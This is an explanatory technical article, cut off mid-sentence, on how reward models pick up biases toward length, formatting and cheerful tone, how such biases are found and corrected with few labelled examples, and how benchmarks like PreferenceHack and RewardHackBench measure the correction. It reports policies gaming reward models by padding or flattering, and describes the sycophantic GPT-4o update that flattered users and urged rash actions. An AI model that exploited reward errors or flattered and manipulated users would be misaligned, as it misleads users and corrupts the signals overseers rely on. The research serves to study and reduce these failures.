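# Correcting reward models for newly discovered biases from few labelled examples, and measuring the correction

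## How reward models learn preferences and how policies exploit their errors

A reward model scores a language model's answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers use the scores to train the language model (the "policy", in this role) or to pick the best of several answers it has written. People could not grade every answer that a training run produces, so training relies mostly on the reward model's scores, and errors in them matter. Some errors are systematic. For example, many reward models give higher scores to long answers, numbered lists or a cheerful tone even where these add nothing. Once somebody has noticed such a bias, researchers now try to correct it with a few dozen labelled examples, and then have to check whether the correction worked.

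*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a test set for reward models, contains a small example of the problem. In response to a prompt about Schrödinger's cat, one answer correctly explains in a single sentence that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, a freely available reward model, scored it 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the sentence false, but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Keeping the error and adding a clause about how paradoxical quantum mechanics is then raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66.

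### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models learn from comparisons in which an annotator sees a prompt x and two answers and marks the better one. Each comparison gives a preference pair, a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that comparisons are appealing because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Comparing answers is also easier than grading them. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course shows two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question most readers could answer even though few could defend a mark out of ten for either poem.

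To get from choices to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r(x, y) and sets the probability that one answer beats another to

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Read this way, the cat scores give the long false answer a 54.5% chance of beating the short true one.

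Training then adjusts the reward model so that the choices the annotators made become as probable as possible. This means minimising the loss

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))],

where E is the average over the preference pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by three points adds about 0.05 to the loss before averaging. One that it ranks wrongly by three points adds about 3.05, so training pushes hardest on the confident mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Since only differences count, adding the same constant to every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 4.48 is uninformative until another answer to the same prompt stands next to it.

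The loss does not include the annotator's reasons for choosing an answer. If the chosen answers in the data tend to be longer, as careful answers often are, a model that scores longer answers slightly higher will rank more of the training pairs correctly, so minimising the loss will reinforce that preference for length. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which uses a public preference dataset from the Skywork project, also notes that the surface cues a reward model learns do predict the chosen answer in its training data. Relying on these cues can cause errors when they do not match quality, as in the cat example.

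More data of the same kind may not help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same set of comparisons, however large, and that an irrelevant feature can look exactly like a relevant one. Errors also have more ordinary causes. *RRM* (2024) lists limited model size, limited training data, and a mismatch between the answers in that data and the ones the policy later writes.

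### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model outputs one number. A language model reads the prompt and the answer and ends with a long vector, its last hidden state h. A second vector of the same length, the reward head w, turns this into a score by an inner product:

r(x, y) = w·h(x, y).

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) bases its correction method on this linearity. If rewriting an answer as a bulleted list changes h by a vector δ, the score changes by exactly w·δ. One can therefore look for a bias toward lists geometrically, as an overlap between w and the shift that lists cause.

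A generative reward model, also called an LLM judge, is a language model prompted in words to judge answers. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes two formats. In one, the model sees a prompt with two answers and replies "A" or "B", which only ranks the two. In the other, it sees a single answer and is asked whether it meets the stated criteria, and the probability it assigns to "Yes" is that answer's score. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) adds that generative reward models can also write critiques, and attributes their growing popularity partly to their reasoning abilities.

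### What developers do with the scores

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which samples n answers from the policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change. Given the three cat answers, best-of-n with URM-LLaMa-3-8B would return the long false one. But best-of-n can raise the probability of any answer at most n-fold. An answer that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts appears in only about one in 600 batches of 16, however high its score.

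Reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, π_ref, because the scores become less trustworthy as the answers depart from the kind that the reward model saw in training. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

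KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of moving away. The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form, which Lamparth and colleagues take as the starting point of their analysis:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The formula multiplies the starting policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

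The exponential can make a rare answer common if its score is high. Suppose an answer has a probability of one in 10,000 under the starting policy and scores one point above all the others, and β is 0.1. Its odds relative to the other answers are multiplied by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so at the optimum the policy gives this answer to that prompt 69% of the time. An answer that the starting policy would never give keeps a probability of zero. Real training runs stop short of the optimum and can only reinforce answers that the policy happens to sample, but they push the policy in the same direction, and just as strongly when the high score is a mistake.

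Small errors grow in the same way. At a β of 0.1, the gap of 0.18 in the cat example multiplies the odds of the long false answer against the short true one by six. At 0.02, the value in one of the experiments by Lamparth and colleagues, it would multiply them by about 8,000, although they used a different reward model whose scores may be on a different scale. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models can rank every pair the same way, and get the same result on a test that counts correct rankings, but still produce different policies.

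### From a bias to reward hacking

A reward model has a bias when it rewards a feature of answers more than that feature contributes to their quality. Length and structure often do improve answers, so rewarding them is an error only when the reward is too large. Many of these features are easy to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters, the number of line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of an answer's words that repeat the question.

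*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and LLM judges preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. These figures alone do not establish a bias, because the structured answers may have been better. Disagreement with human judges is stronger evidence, and it exceeded 50% for vague answers and for answers full of jargon.

Different reward models have different biases. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the internals of reward models, probed two of them and found that ArmoRM rewards a confident tone and heavy formatting, while a Skywork model penalises both. It used only two pairs of answers per feature, so this is a hint at most. Firmer evidence comes from the tests that Liu and colleagues ran for HARVE on eight open reward models. When the worse answer was a professional text stripped of its proper caveats, the models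 picked the better one in 21% to 77% of pairs. On chat questions from RM-Bench in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, they picked the correct answer in 17% to 55% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing, and only one of the eight scored above a third.

To see what a bias does to a policy, write the reward as r = q + b·φ, where q is the answer's true quality, φ is the amount of the favoured feature, and b is the strength of the bias. The factor in the optimum then splits in two:

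exp(r/β) = exp(q/β) · exp(b·φ/β).

The second part multiplies the probability of every answer that has the feature, good or bad. Whenever the bonus for the feature exceeds the reward lost to lower quality, the worse answer gains probability relative to the better one. This is reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. It requires no intention, since the training algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. Padding an answer is usually easier than improving its physics, so a policy will often find padding first during training.

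OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case from a deployed product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI does not say whether a learned reward model produced the signal. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", but the habit spread to responses outside that setting. The fine-tuning data of a later model, GPT-5.5, also contained many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin".

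### The cost of retraining

One remedy is to collect a new preference set in which the favoured feature no longer predicts the chosen answer, and to retrain the reward model on it. According to Lambert's textbook, getting the most out of human preference data can take hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, repeated rounds of training and very detailed instructions to annotators. Specialist subjects also require specialists. For 784 pairs of answers on law, policy and compliance, Liu and colleagues had two attorneys draft or revise the questions and correct answers, and three law students review every pair. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback among the problems that improving RLHF itself will not fully solve.

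Retraining is also slow, and developers discover biases one at a time. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the source of the goblins, so the company added an instruction to the model's prompt instead. A developer who collects a new dataset for each bias will always be some months behind. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* calls the cycle of collecting data and retraining "costly and reactive", and proposes using a handful of examples instead.

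Few-shot adaptation changes a reward model's judgements with a small labelled set, from about eight to a few hundred examples. It is plausible because the model can already tell good answers from bad ones in many respects, and the examples only have to show that one feature should count for less.

If a corrected reward model prefers the right answer on biased pairs it has not seen before, that does not prove that the bias is gone or that a policy trained on the model will give better answers, though people usually infer both. A reward model that had merely learned to mark down long answers would pass any test in which the wrong answer is always the long one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also points out that high accuracy on data like the training data does not guarantee a well-aligned result. The test pairs stay fixed, while the policy keeps writing new answers and moves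 towards whatever the reward model still overrates.

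## How a bias is discovered and turned into labelled examples

Before anyone can correct a bias with a few dozen examples, somebody has to work out which feature the reward model overrates.

### What makes a preference a bias

If the reward is again quality plus a bonus for the feature, r = q + b·φ, the scores of two answers to the same prompt differ by

Δr = Δq + b·Δφ.

When long answers score higher on average, the cause could be either higher quality or a bias toward length. The usual way to separate the two is to compare a counterfactual pair, which is two answers that differ in the feature being tested and, ideally, in nothing else. If adding the feature doesn't change quality (Δq = 0), the whole difference in score is bias.

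In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) ran this test on formatting. They took answers that contained bold text, a list, emojis or some other pattern and removed only that pattern, which gave them 200 pairs per pattern. An unbiased model should pick the formatted version about half the time. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an open scalar reward model, picked the version with bold text in 95.5% of pairs and the version with emojis in 15%, so a model can be biased against a pattern as well as towards one.

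This test assumes that bold text adds no value, but readers may disagree. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of the public site Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the preferred answers contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of the others. This is only a correlation, but if bold text helps people find the main point, a reward model should favour it slightly.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but an LLM judge picks the version with the feature less than half the time. This test avoids flagging useful features, but it also misses errors that the judge and the reward model share, and features that help slightly but earn far too much reward, since the judge will like those too. Shared errors are a real worry, since GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, picked the formatted version in 76% to 90% of pairs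 for every pattern that Zhang and colleagues tried. Wang and colleagues used a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and looked through the final candidates by hand.

Some features are good in one answer and bad in another, and here the definition needs care:

- **Length.** One candidate bias on the list of Wang and colleagues is a "Notes" section in code documentation that sets out assumptions and edge cases. For a beginner with a one-line bug this is padding. For somebody about to put the code into production it may be the most useful part of the answer. A fair pair for length adds words that carry no information the user needs.
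- **Hedging.** He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, give the example of a user who says that a model should now reach about 70% accuracy, with a variation of about two points between runs, and asks what to expect. An answer that adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" has invented a number. An answer that says "70%, give or take two points" also hedges, and it is better than a flat "70%".
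- **Agreement.** A user who says that the moon rocks are props should meet disagreement, and one who says that the Moon causes the tides should not. The bias is toward agreeing with false claims. A developer who collects examples only of users who are wrong may teach the reward model to favour contradiction.

The choice of prompts also affects which biases are found. On a broad mixture of prompts, Wang and colleagues found that the reward model Skywork-V2-8B favoured only one of seven formatting features, bold text. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. This preference may well be correct, since a list suits a sequence of steps, and a developer who removed it for all prompts could make the how-to answers worse.

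### Searching for biases with a language model

If nobody has a bias in mind, a language model can suggest candidates. Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as "User asks for affirmation on their belief in a conspiracy theory", and had language models generate prompts for each. Six open models answered the prompts, and the reward model Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers. Another language model then looked for features that separated high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. The researchers had reversed the scores it was shown, so the answers the reward model had scored highly were presented as poor ones. This nudged the language model toward suggesting undesirable features.

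Each topic started with 64 candidates. For each candidate, a language model rewrote answers to add the feature, and the researchers measured how much the reward changed and how often the judge preferred the new version. They kept the candidates with a high reward and a low judge preference rate, generated four variations of each, and repeated the test, for five rounds and about 320 candidates per topic. They then tested the remaining candidates on new prompts with three different rewriting models and reviewed them manually. This left 17 candidates, from seven of the 20 topics. On an unseen test set, ten of them had statistically significant effects on both the reward and the judge's preference. The other seven may have real but weak effects, or they may be chance results, which a search through thousands of candidates can produce.

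The strangest discovery was a liking for three spaces between words. The search reached it by accident, after one sampled answer had contained a typo:

| Round | Candidate feature | Change in reward | Share of pairs in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

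None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so comparing high-scoring and low-scoring answers would not have revealed this bias. Their absence also makes the bias less important, because training reinforces only what a policy already writes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the biases they found may never appear in a trained policy.

In their other, more worrying case, the search produced the description "a brief quotation attributed to a named official" for questions about plausible but made-up events. One original answer said it could not provide information about a newspaper's corrections. The rewritten version added that the newspaper's editor-in-chief, Jane Doe, had said "That's false." The researchers suspected a broader bias and wrote their own description of it, covering any specific false detail that isn't obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52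 on average, while the judge preferred the result in only 16% of pairs. Examples built only from the search's narrower description would have covered fake quotations and perhaps little else.

To see what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases in a reward model, such as a bonus for answers that open with "Sure". The first step often identified the planted feature even when they added a lot of noise to the scores. It did worst when almost all or almost none of the sampled answers had the feature. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

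### Learning explanations from score changes

He and colleagues train a language model, RewardExplainer, to explain why a particular reward model scored one of two answers higher. To check an explanation such as "restates the question before answering", another language model adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Explanations that pass both tests become the preferred examples in a further round of training, and those that fail become the rejected examples.

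This training helped. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, 48% of a small trained explainer's explanations passed both tests, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without such training. The tests are lenient, though, because a rise or fall of any size counts. If the edits moved the score up or down at random, about a quarter of the explanations would still pass.

A correct explanation need not describe a bias. When a user asked why cattle can fly, adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of a confused answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03, as it should have. He and colleagues therefore count an explanation as a potential bias only if it passes both tests and comes from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human label. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, after GPT-5.5 had merged and filtered the candidates, they obtained six:

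- padding,
- polished wording,
- repeating the user's own details,
- widening the scope of the answer,
- assertive wording,
- invented figures for uncertainty.

Disagreement with the human label is only indirect evidence of a bias, because the label applies to the whole answer. A reward model may rank a pair wrongly because it missed a factual error, and a harmless behaviour in the same answer will then look like a bias. The explainer was also already disposed towards known reward-hacking patterns, since about a fifth of its training examples came from collections of them, including PreferenceHack. Most of the six biases would be familiar to anyone who works on reward models, but triple spacing would not.

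### Noticing a bias in a deployed model

Sometimes the people who use the policy are the first to notice a bias. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it markedly more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company had meant to make the model more intuitive and helpful.

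In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. It had put too much weight on short-term feedback for this update, and the answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous". An answer can please a user at the time and still be bad for them, so checking a reward model against the same quick ratings would not have exposed the bias.

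Watching a deployed model reveals biases that have already affected a policy, which is an advantage over searching a reward model. But it reveals them late, and a complaint describes behaviour without identifying the cause. For example, "too flattering" could mean praise for bad work, agreement with false claims or encouragement of rash plans, so someone has to decide which of these to correct and write examples for each.

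### Four ways to build a pair

Suppose a reward model is known to overrate a cheerful tone. The table shows four ways to turn this bias into a labelled pair for the question "Why is winter colder than summer?"

| Construction | Answer A | Answer B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature added to the wrong answer only | The Earth's axis tilts, so in winter your hemisphere leans away from the Sun. | Great question! In winter the Earth is farther from the Sun. Stay warm! | A is better |
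| One fault, same length and structure | The Earth's axis tilts, so in winter your hemisphere leans away from the Sun. | The Earth's axis tilts, so in winter your hemisphere leans towards the Sun. | A is better |
| Same content, only the feature varies | The Earth's axis tilts, so in winter your hemisphere leans away from the Sun. | Great question! The Earth's axis tilts, so in winter your hemisphere leans away from the Sun. Stay warm! | A is better, if the developer regards the cheer as a flaw |
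| Two equally good answers | The Earth's axis tilts, so in winter your hemisphere leans away from the Sun. | Happy to explain! Your half of the planet leans away from the Sun in winter, because the Earth's axis tilts. | Tie |

Adding the feature to the wrong answer is a natural choice because it recreates the situation in which the reward model fails. To build their corrective pairs, He and colleagues leave the answer that people preferred unchanged and have GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected one. But a reward model can get such a pair right either by using knowledge of astronomy or by penalizing cheerfulness. If every pair has the same form, penalizing cheerfulness is easier to learn, and training will reinforce it just as much.

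Inserting a single fault removes that shortcut. Both answers have the same tone and nearly the same length, so Δφ is zero and only the content can explain the label. Training on such pairs makes the reward model penalise errors more. It does not directly reduce the bonus for cheerfulness, because both answers receive the same bonus and it cancels out.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use a looser version in Crome, the training method they present in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The rewrite may also change the answer's length and style slightly.

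Pairs that differ only in the feature measure the bias most directly, and Zhang and colleagues used such pairs for their tests. As training data, these pairs have a strong but imprecise effect. In another experiment, they removed every example containing a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest, which then picked the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the dataset or at most about 500 pairs, raised this to 77.5%. The same number of pairs with the labels reversed could presumably make the model favour answers without lists just as quickly. The usual loss, −log σ(Δr), encourages such overcorrection because it keeps falling as the reward gap between the two answers widens, however strong the preference already is.

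### Labelling a tie

A tie label gives training a place to stop. Srivastava and colleagues use the loss

L_tie = −½ [log σ(Δr) + log σ(−Δr)],

which is the average of the losses for "A is better" and "B is better". It is smallest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 for a gap of one point and to 1.55 for a gap of three, whichever answer is ahead. For the winter question, this loss would push the bonus for cheerfulness toward zero, where a label in favour of the plain answer would push it below zero.

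The hard part is finding two answers that are equally good. A language model that rewrites an answer in another style may drop a detail or sharpen an explanation, which makes the tie label wrong. Srivastava and colleagues mostly avoid such rewrites by attaching two existing answers to an unrelated question. If the question is how to reset a router, two answers about winter are both useless, and neither should score higher for its tone. With this method, the developer does not need to know which features the reward model overrates.

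Experiments by Srivastava and colleagues suggest that this lesson carries over at least partly to answers that do address the question, although a reward model could learn to give all irrelevant answers the same score and keep its bias everywhere else. They compared several kinds of tie with training on quality edits alone, and every kind improved robustness. Ties from unrelated questions gave the best average on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Ties in which a language model rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one gave the best results on reWordBench, which tests whether rankings survive edits that preserve meaning. For a developer who already knows which surface feature to neutralise, reWordBench is the more relevant test, so content-matched ties may be worth their extra risk.

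### Rewriting artefacts

A language model asked to edit an answer usually also makes changes it wasn't asked for, such as correcting spelling, smoothing sentences and adding phrases it often uses. If it rewrites only the worse answer in each pair, these changes predict the label as reliably as the intended feature does. A reward model trained on the pairs may then learn to give lower scores to text in the rewriter's style, and it will still do well on any test pairs made the same way.

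Artefacts distort measurements too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tested a feature that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to 30% of the words, but only in reviews that started with a vowel, and then asked GPT-4o to change the opening and nothing else. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when it lost its initial vowel, which makes it look as if the reward model penalises an initial vowel by two points.

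Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o takes the rewritten review and restores the initial vowel, which gives a third version, also without typos. This version scored −5.6 as well. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of zero, which is correct. For an answer y that has the feature, the estimate is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, without), with)) − R(Re(y, without)),

where R is the reward and Re stands for a rewrite. For answers that lack the feature, the order is reversed. Averaging δ over many answers gives the effect of the feature. In the vowel experiment this average stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the estimate from single rewrites drifted further and further from the truth.

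The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the edit, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the feature. A rewriter that fixes typos when asked for a formal style, but leaves them alone when asked for a casual one, would violate the first assumption. Rewriting twice does not cost much. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to process 25,000 reviews.

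For real reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short answers gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also looked at OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 trained to remove several biases, including length. The improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complex answers. Zhang and colleagues found another side effect in the same model, which picked the version with a list in 84% of pairs, up from 68.5% before the correction.

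The automated searches are only partly protected against the possibility that rewriting itself changes the score. Wang and colleagues define their pairs as two rewrites, one with the feature and one without, but to save money they used the original answer as the version without it. They used three rewriting models from different companies, which guards against effects specific to one model but not against effects common to all three. The two-way test of He and colleagues is a better safeguard. If rewriting alone raised the score, adding a behaviour would appear to raise it, but removing the behaviour would not lower it. Their corrective pairs lack this protection because GPT-4o rewrites only the rejected answers.

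Reber and colleagues propose double rewriting for measurement, but it can also be applied to training data. A developer can run the better answer through the same rewriter, with the instruction to leave the feature out, so that both answers in the pair have the rewriter's style.

### Who supplies the label

When a developer adds a feature to a wrong answer, the label from the original pair is kept, on the assumption that the edit did not reverse the verdict. He and colleagues had GPT-4o check this in a separate call. When the developer inserts a fault, the edit determines the label, provided that the fault is real. If only the feature varies, somebody has to decide whether it is a flaw, which no amount of data can determine. Labelling a pair as a tie requires a similar decision, except with unrelated questions, where labelling takes almost no effort.

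"Few labels" can therefore mean several things. He and colleagues looked for biases in 50 pairs per reward model, but the explainer that analysed those pairs had been trained on 4,825 examples with explanations written by GPT-4o and on edits to another 4,000 pairs. For each bias, they then drew 500 pairs from an existing preference dataset for GPT-4o to rewrite. For RM-Mistral-7B, with six biases, this comes to about 3,000 attempts, of which 775 passed the checks. The process used little new human judgement, and most of the text was machine-generated.

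Machine-written pairs are cheap to produce, but their mistakes are not independent. If GPT-4o treats a necessary caveat as padding, it will probably do so in many of the 775 pairs, and more pairs from the same source will repeat the error. A person who reads 30 of the 775 pairs has a good chance of noticing it.

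## Pairwise accuracy against biased alternatives and what it can show

After correcting a reward model, developers usually test it on new pairs of answers like those that exposed the bias. Each pair contains a better answer and a biased alternative, a worse answer with the feature the reward model overrates. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score.

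### How to read the score

For N pairs, the measure is

A = (1/N) · Σ 1[r(xᵢ, gᵢ) > r(xᵢ, hᵢ)],

where gᵢ is the better answer to prompt xᵢ, hᵢ is the biased alternative, and 1[…] is one if the inequality holds and zero if it doesn't. Liu and colleagues, who use the measure to test HARVE, call it the gold-preference rate.

Take the reward from the earlier sections, r = q + b·φ. Let Δq be the better answer's lead in quality and Δφ the extra amount of the feature in the biased alternative. The model then ranks a pair correctly when

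Δq > b·Δφ.

The result therefore depends on both the strength of the bias and how bad the biased alternatives are. If they are bad enough, even a strongly biased model will rank most pairs correctly. Strictly, q must be the quality that the model can detect, because a model that can't identify the right answer can't reward it.

The strict inequality counts a tie as a failure, so a model that gave every answer the same score would get 0%. Ties are rare for scalar reward models, whose scores have many decimal places, but common for judges that give whole-number scores out of ten. Suppose such a judge ranks 50% of pairs correctly, ties on 30% and gets 20% wrong. It scores 50% under the strict rule and 65% if each tie earns half a point.

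Random guessing scores 50%, and so does a judge that always picks the first answer, if the order is random. But a model with a strong bias can also score 50%, if the bias outweighs the difference in quality in half of the pairs.

Scores far below 50% cannot come from guessing. A model that gets 2% of pairs right can tell the two kinds of answer apart almost perfectly, and reversing all its verdicts would give 98%. An adaptation could therefore score high by reversing the model's preference for the feature, without removing its sensitivity to that feature.

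### PreferenceHack

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* introduced PreferenceHack in July 2025 as a test of few-shot adaptation. It covers biases toward length, list formats and a positive tone. Each bias has a text split and an image split, in which the two answers are captions for a picture. Each of the six splits has 80 pairs for adapting a model and 920 for testing it. In one place the paper counts seven splits and also lists numerical and orientation biases, but it reports results for six.

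GPT-4o-mini wrote all the biased alternatives. The table shows how they differ from the better answers and how two judges scored without adaptation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a small open model that accepts images.

| Split | Better answer | Biased alternative | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A person's short summary of a Reddit post | A repetitive summary with no added facts | 3.91% | 1.41% |
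| Format | The chatbot reply that annotators preferred | The other reply, rewritten as an unhelpful list | 48.04% | 41.63% |
| Positivity | An ordinary answer to an instruction | A flattering version without useful information | 92.39% | 88.70% |
| Image and length | A correct caption | A wrong caption, made longer | 22.35% | 18.75% |
| Image and format | A correct caption | A wrong caption, made into a list | 55.78% | 48.30% |
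| Image and positivity | A correct caption | A wrong caption, made upbeat | 87.65% | 82.15% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the short summary in only 13 of 920 pairs, even though the prompt told the judges to ignore length, style and tone.

The splits differ in more than the feature, so these figures need some care. The paper's main text describes the biased alternatives as factually wrong, but the code for the length split only prompts GPT-4o-mini for a verbose summary of about five sentences. Such a summary can be accurate, and some readers might prefer it to a Reddit user's single line, so the 3.91% accuracy may partly reflect reasonable differences of opinion. GPT-4o did better on the image version, where every long caption is also wrong, but 22.35% is still far below chance.

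The positivity split has the opposite problem. The instructions to GPT-4o-mini included "Don't contain useful information", which makes Δq very large. GPT-4o's 92.39% accuracy may mean that it has little bias toward cheerfulness, or only that it can detect an empty answer.

Accuracy also depends on how the verdict is obtained. When the researchers took it from the model's token probabilities instead of from a written judgement, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 1.41% to 17.72% on length, and another open model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, rose from 14.46% to 45.54%. Neither model had seen any examples. An adaptation method that reads token probabilities should therefore be compared with the token-probability figures, or gains from the change of format will be attributed to the adaptation.

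### Newer judges

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested somewhat newer models, though none from 2026, on a related benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. They started from pairs with human labels and had Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrite both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and toning it down in the better one. They then compared each judge's verdicts on the original and the rewritten pairs. Their bias sensitivity rate is

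BSR = (pairs right before and wrong after) / (pairs right before).

The comparison separates bias from factual error. A judge that prefers "the square root of 36 is 7" in both versions has made an arithmetic mistake, so the pair doesn't count towards its measured bias.

On length, the rate was 66.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 30.5% for o4-mini, 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The last figure implies that Claude ranked at least 79% of the rewritten length pairs correctly. GPT-4o ranked only 3.91% correctly on PreferenceHack, but the pairs are too different for a direct comparison. Still, the stronger judges could clearly resist padding at least some of the time.

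Accuracy on the original pairs did not predict bias sensitivity. Skywork-Reward-V2 and a model trained for RewardBench 2 are both scalar reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. Their accuracy on the original pairs was nearly the same, at 83.0% and 83.1%, but their overall bias sensitivity rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

However, some of these flips are noise. A judge's verdict on a close pair may change after any rewrite, and the rate counts only changes from right to wrong. For the Skywork model, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a difference that chance could produce (p = 0.056). For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the numbers were 1,087 and 118, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

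The benchmark may also miss biases that most judges share. After the rewriting, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro judge the pairs again and kept only those on which it agreed with the human label. This removes pairs in which the rewrite reversed the true order, as intended, but it also removes pairs that Gemini misjudged because of the added feature. Of 500 length pairs, 291 remained, and nobody knows how many of the other 209 were removed because Gemini misjudged them.

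### RewardHackBench

RewardHackBench, which Liu and colleagues published with HARVE in June 2026, is a test of this kind for scalar reward models. It contains 1,203 pairs in 13 patterns. Eight patterns come from the 784 professional pairs described earlier and include invented court cases, heavy legal jargon, a reversed burden of proof and missing caveats. The other five come from LLMBar, an existing test of whether judges notice that an answer ignores the instructions. Liu and colleagues kept 967 pairs for testing.

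GPT-5-mini made the faulty answers in the professional pairs by rewriting each correct answer to introduce one fault while keeping its length and structure. In one pair, a tenant with mould and broken heating asks how to fight an eviction. Both answers explain the relevant defences in similar legal language, but the worse one supports them with invented or irrelevant authorities. The faulty answers are on average only 1% longer than the correct ones, so preferring short answers doesn't help a reward model pick the correct one.

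The eight models' averages ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, but accuracy differed much more between patterns. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B averaged 74% but scored 100% on the reversed burden of proof and 21.4% on missing caveats. Larger models weren't always more accurate, since a Skywork model with 3 billion parameters averaged 82.8% and an InternLM2 model with 20 billion averaged 79.9%.

Two of the patterns are more informative together than apart. In one, the worse answer replaces the advice with legal disclaimers, and in the other it lacks caveats that the law requires.

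| Reward model | Disclaimers instead of an answer | Proper caveats removed |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 98.6% | 21.4% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 92.9% | 40.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 98.6% | 57.1% |
| InternLM2-reward-1.8B | 64.3% | 74.3% |

A model that penalised all cautious language would do very well in the first column and badly in the second, as GRM-Llama-3.2-3B does. On the first column alone, it would look like one of the most robust models in the set. The contrast suggests that some of the 98.6% comes from a bias against caution, although the two patterns are not exact opposites, because an answer made of disclaimers is also useless.

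### Sampling error

A score from a limited number of pairs has a margin of error. For a 95% interval it is roughly

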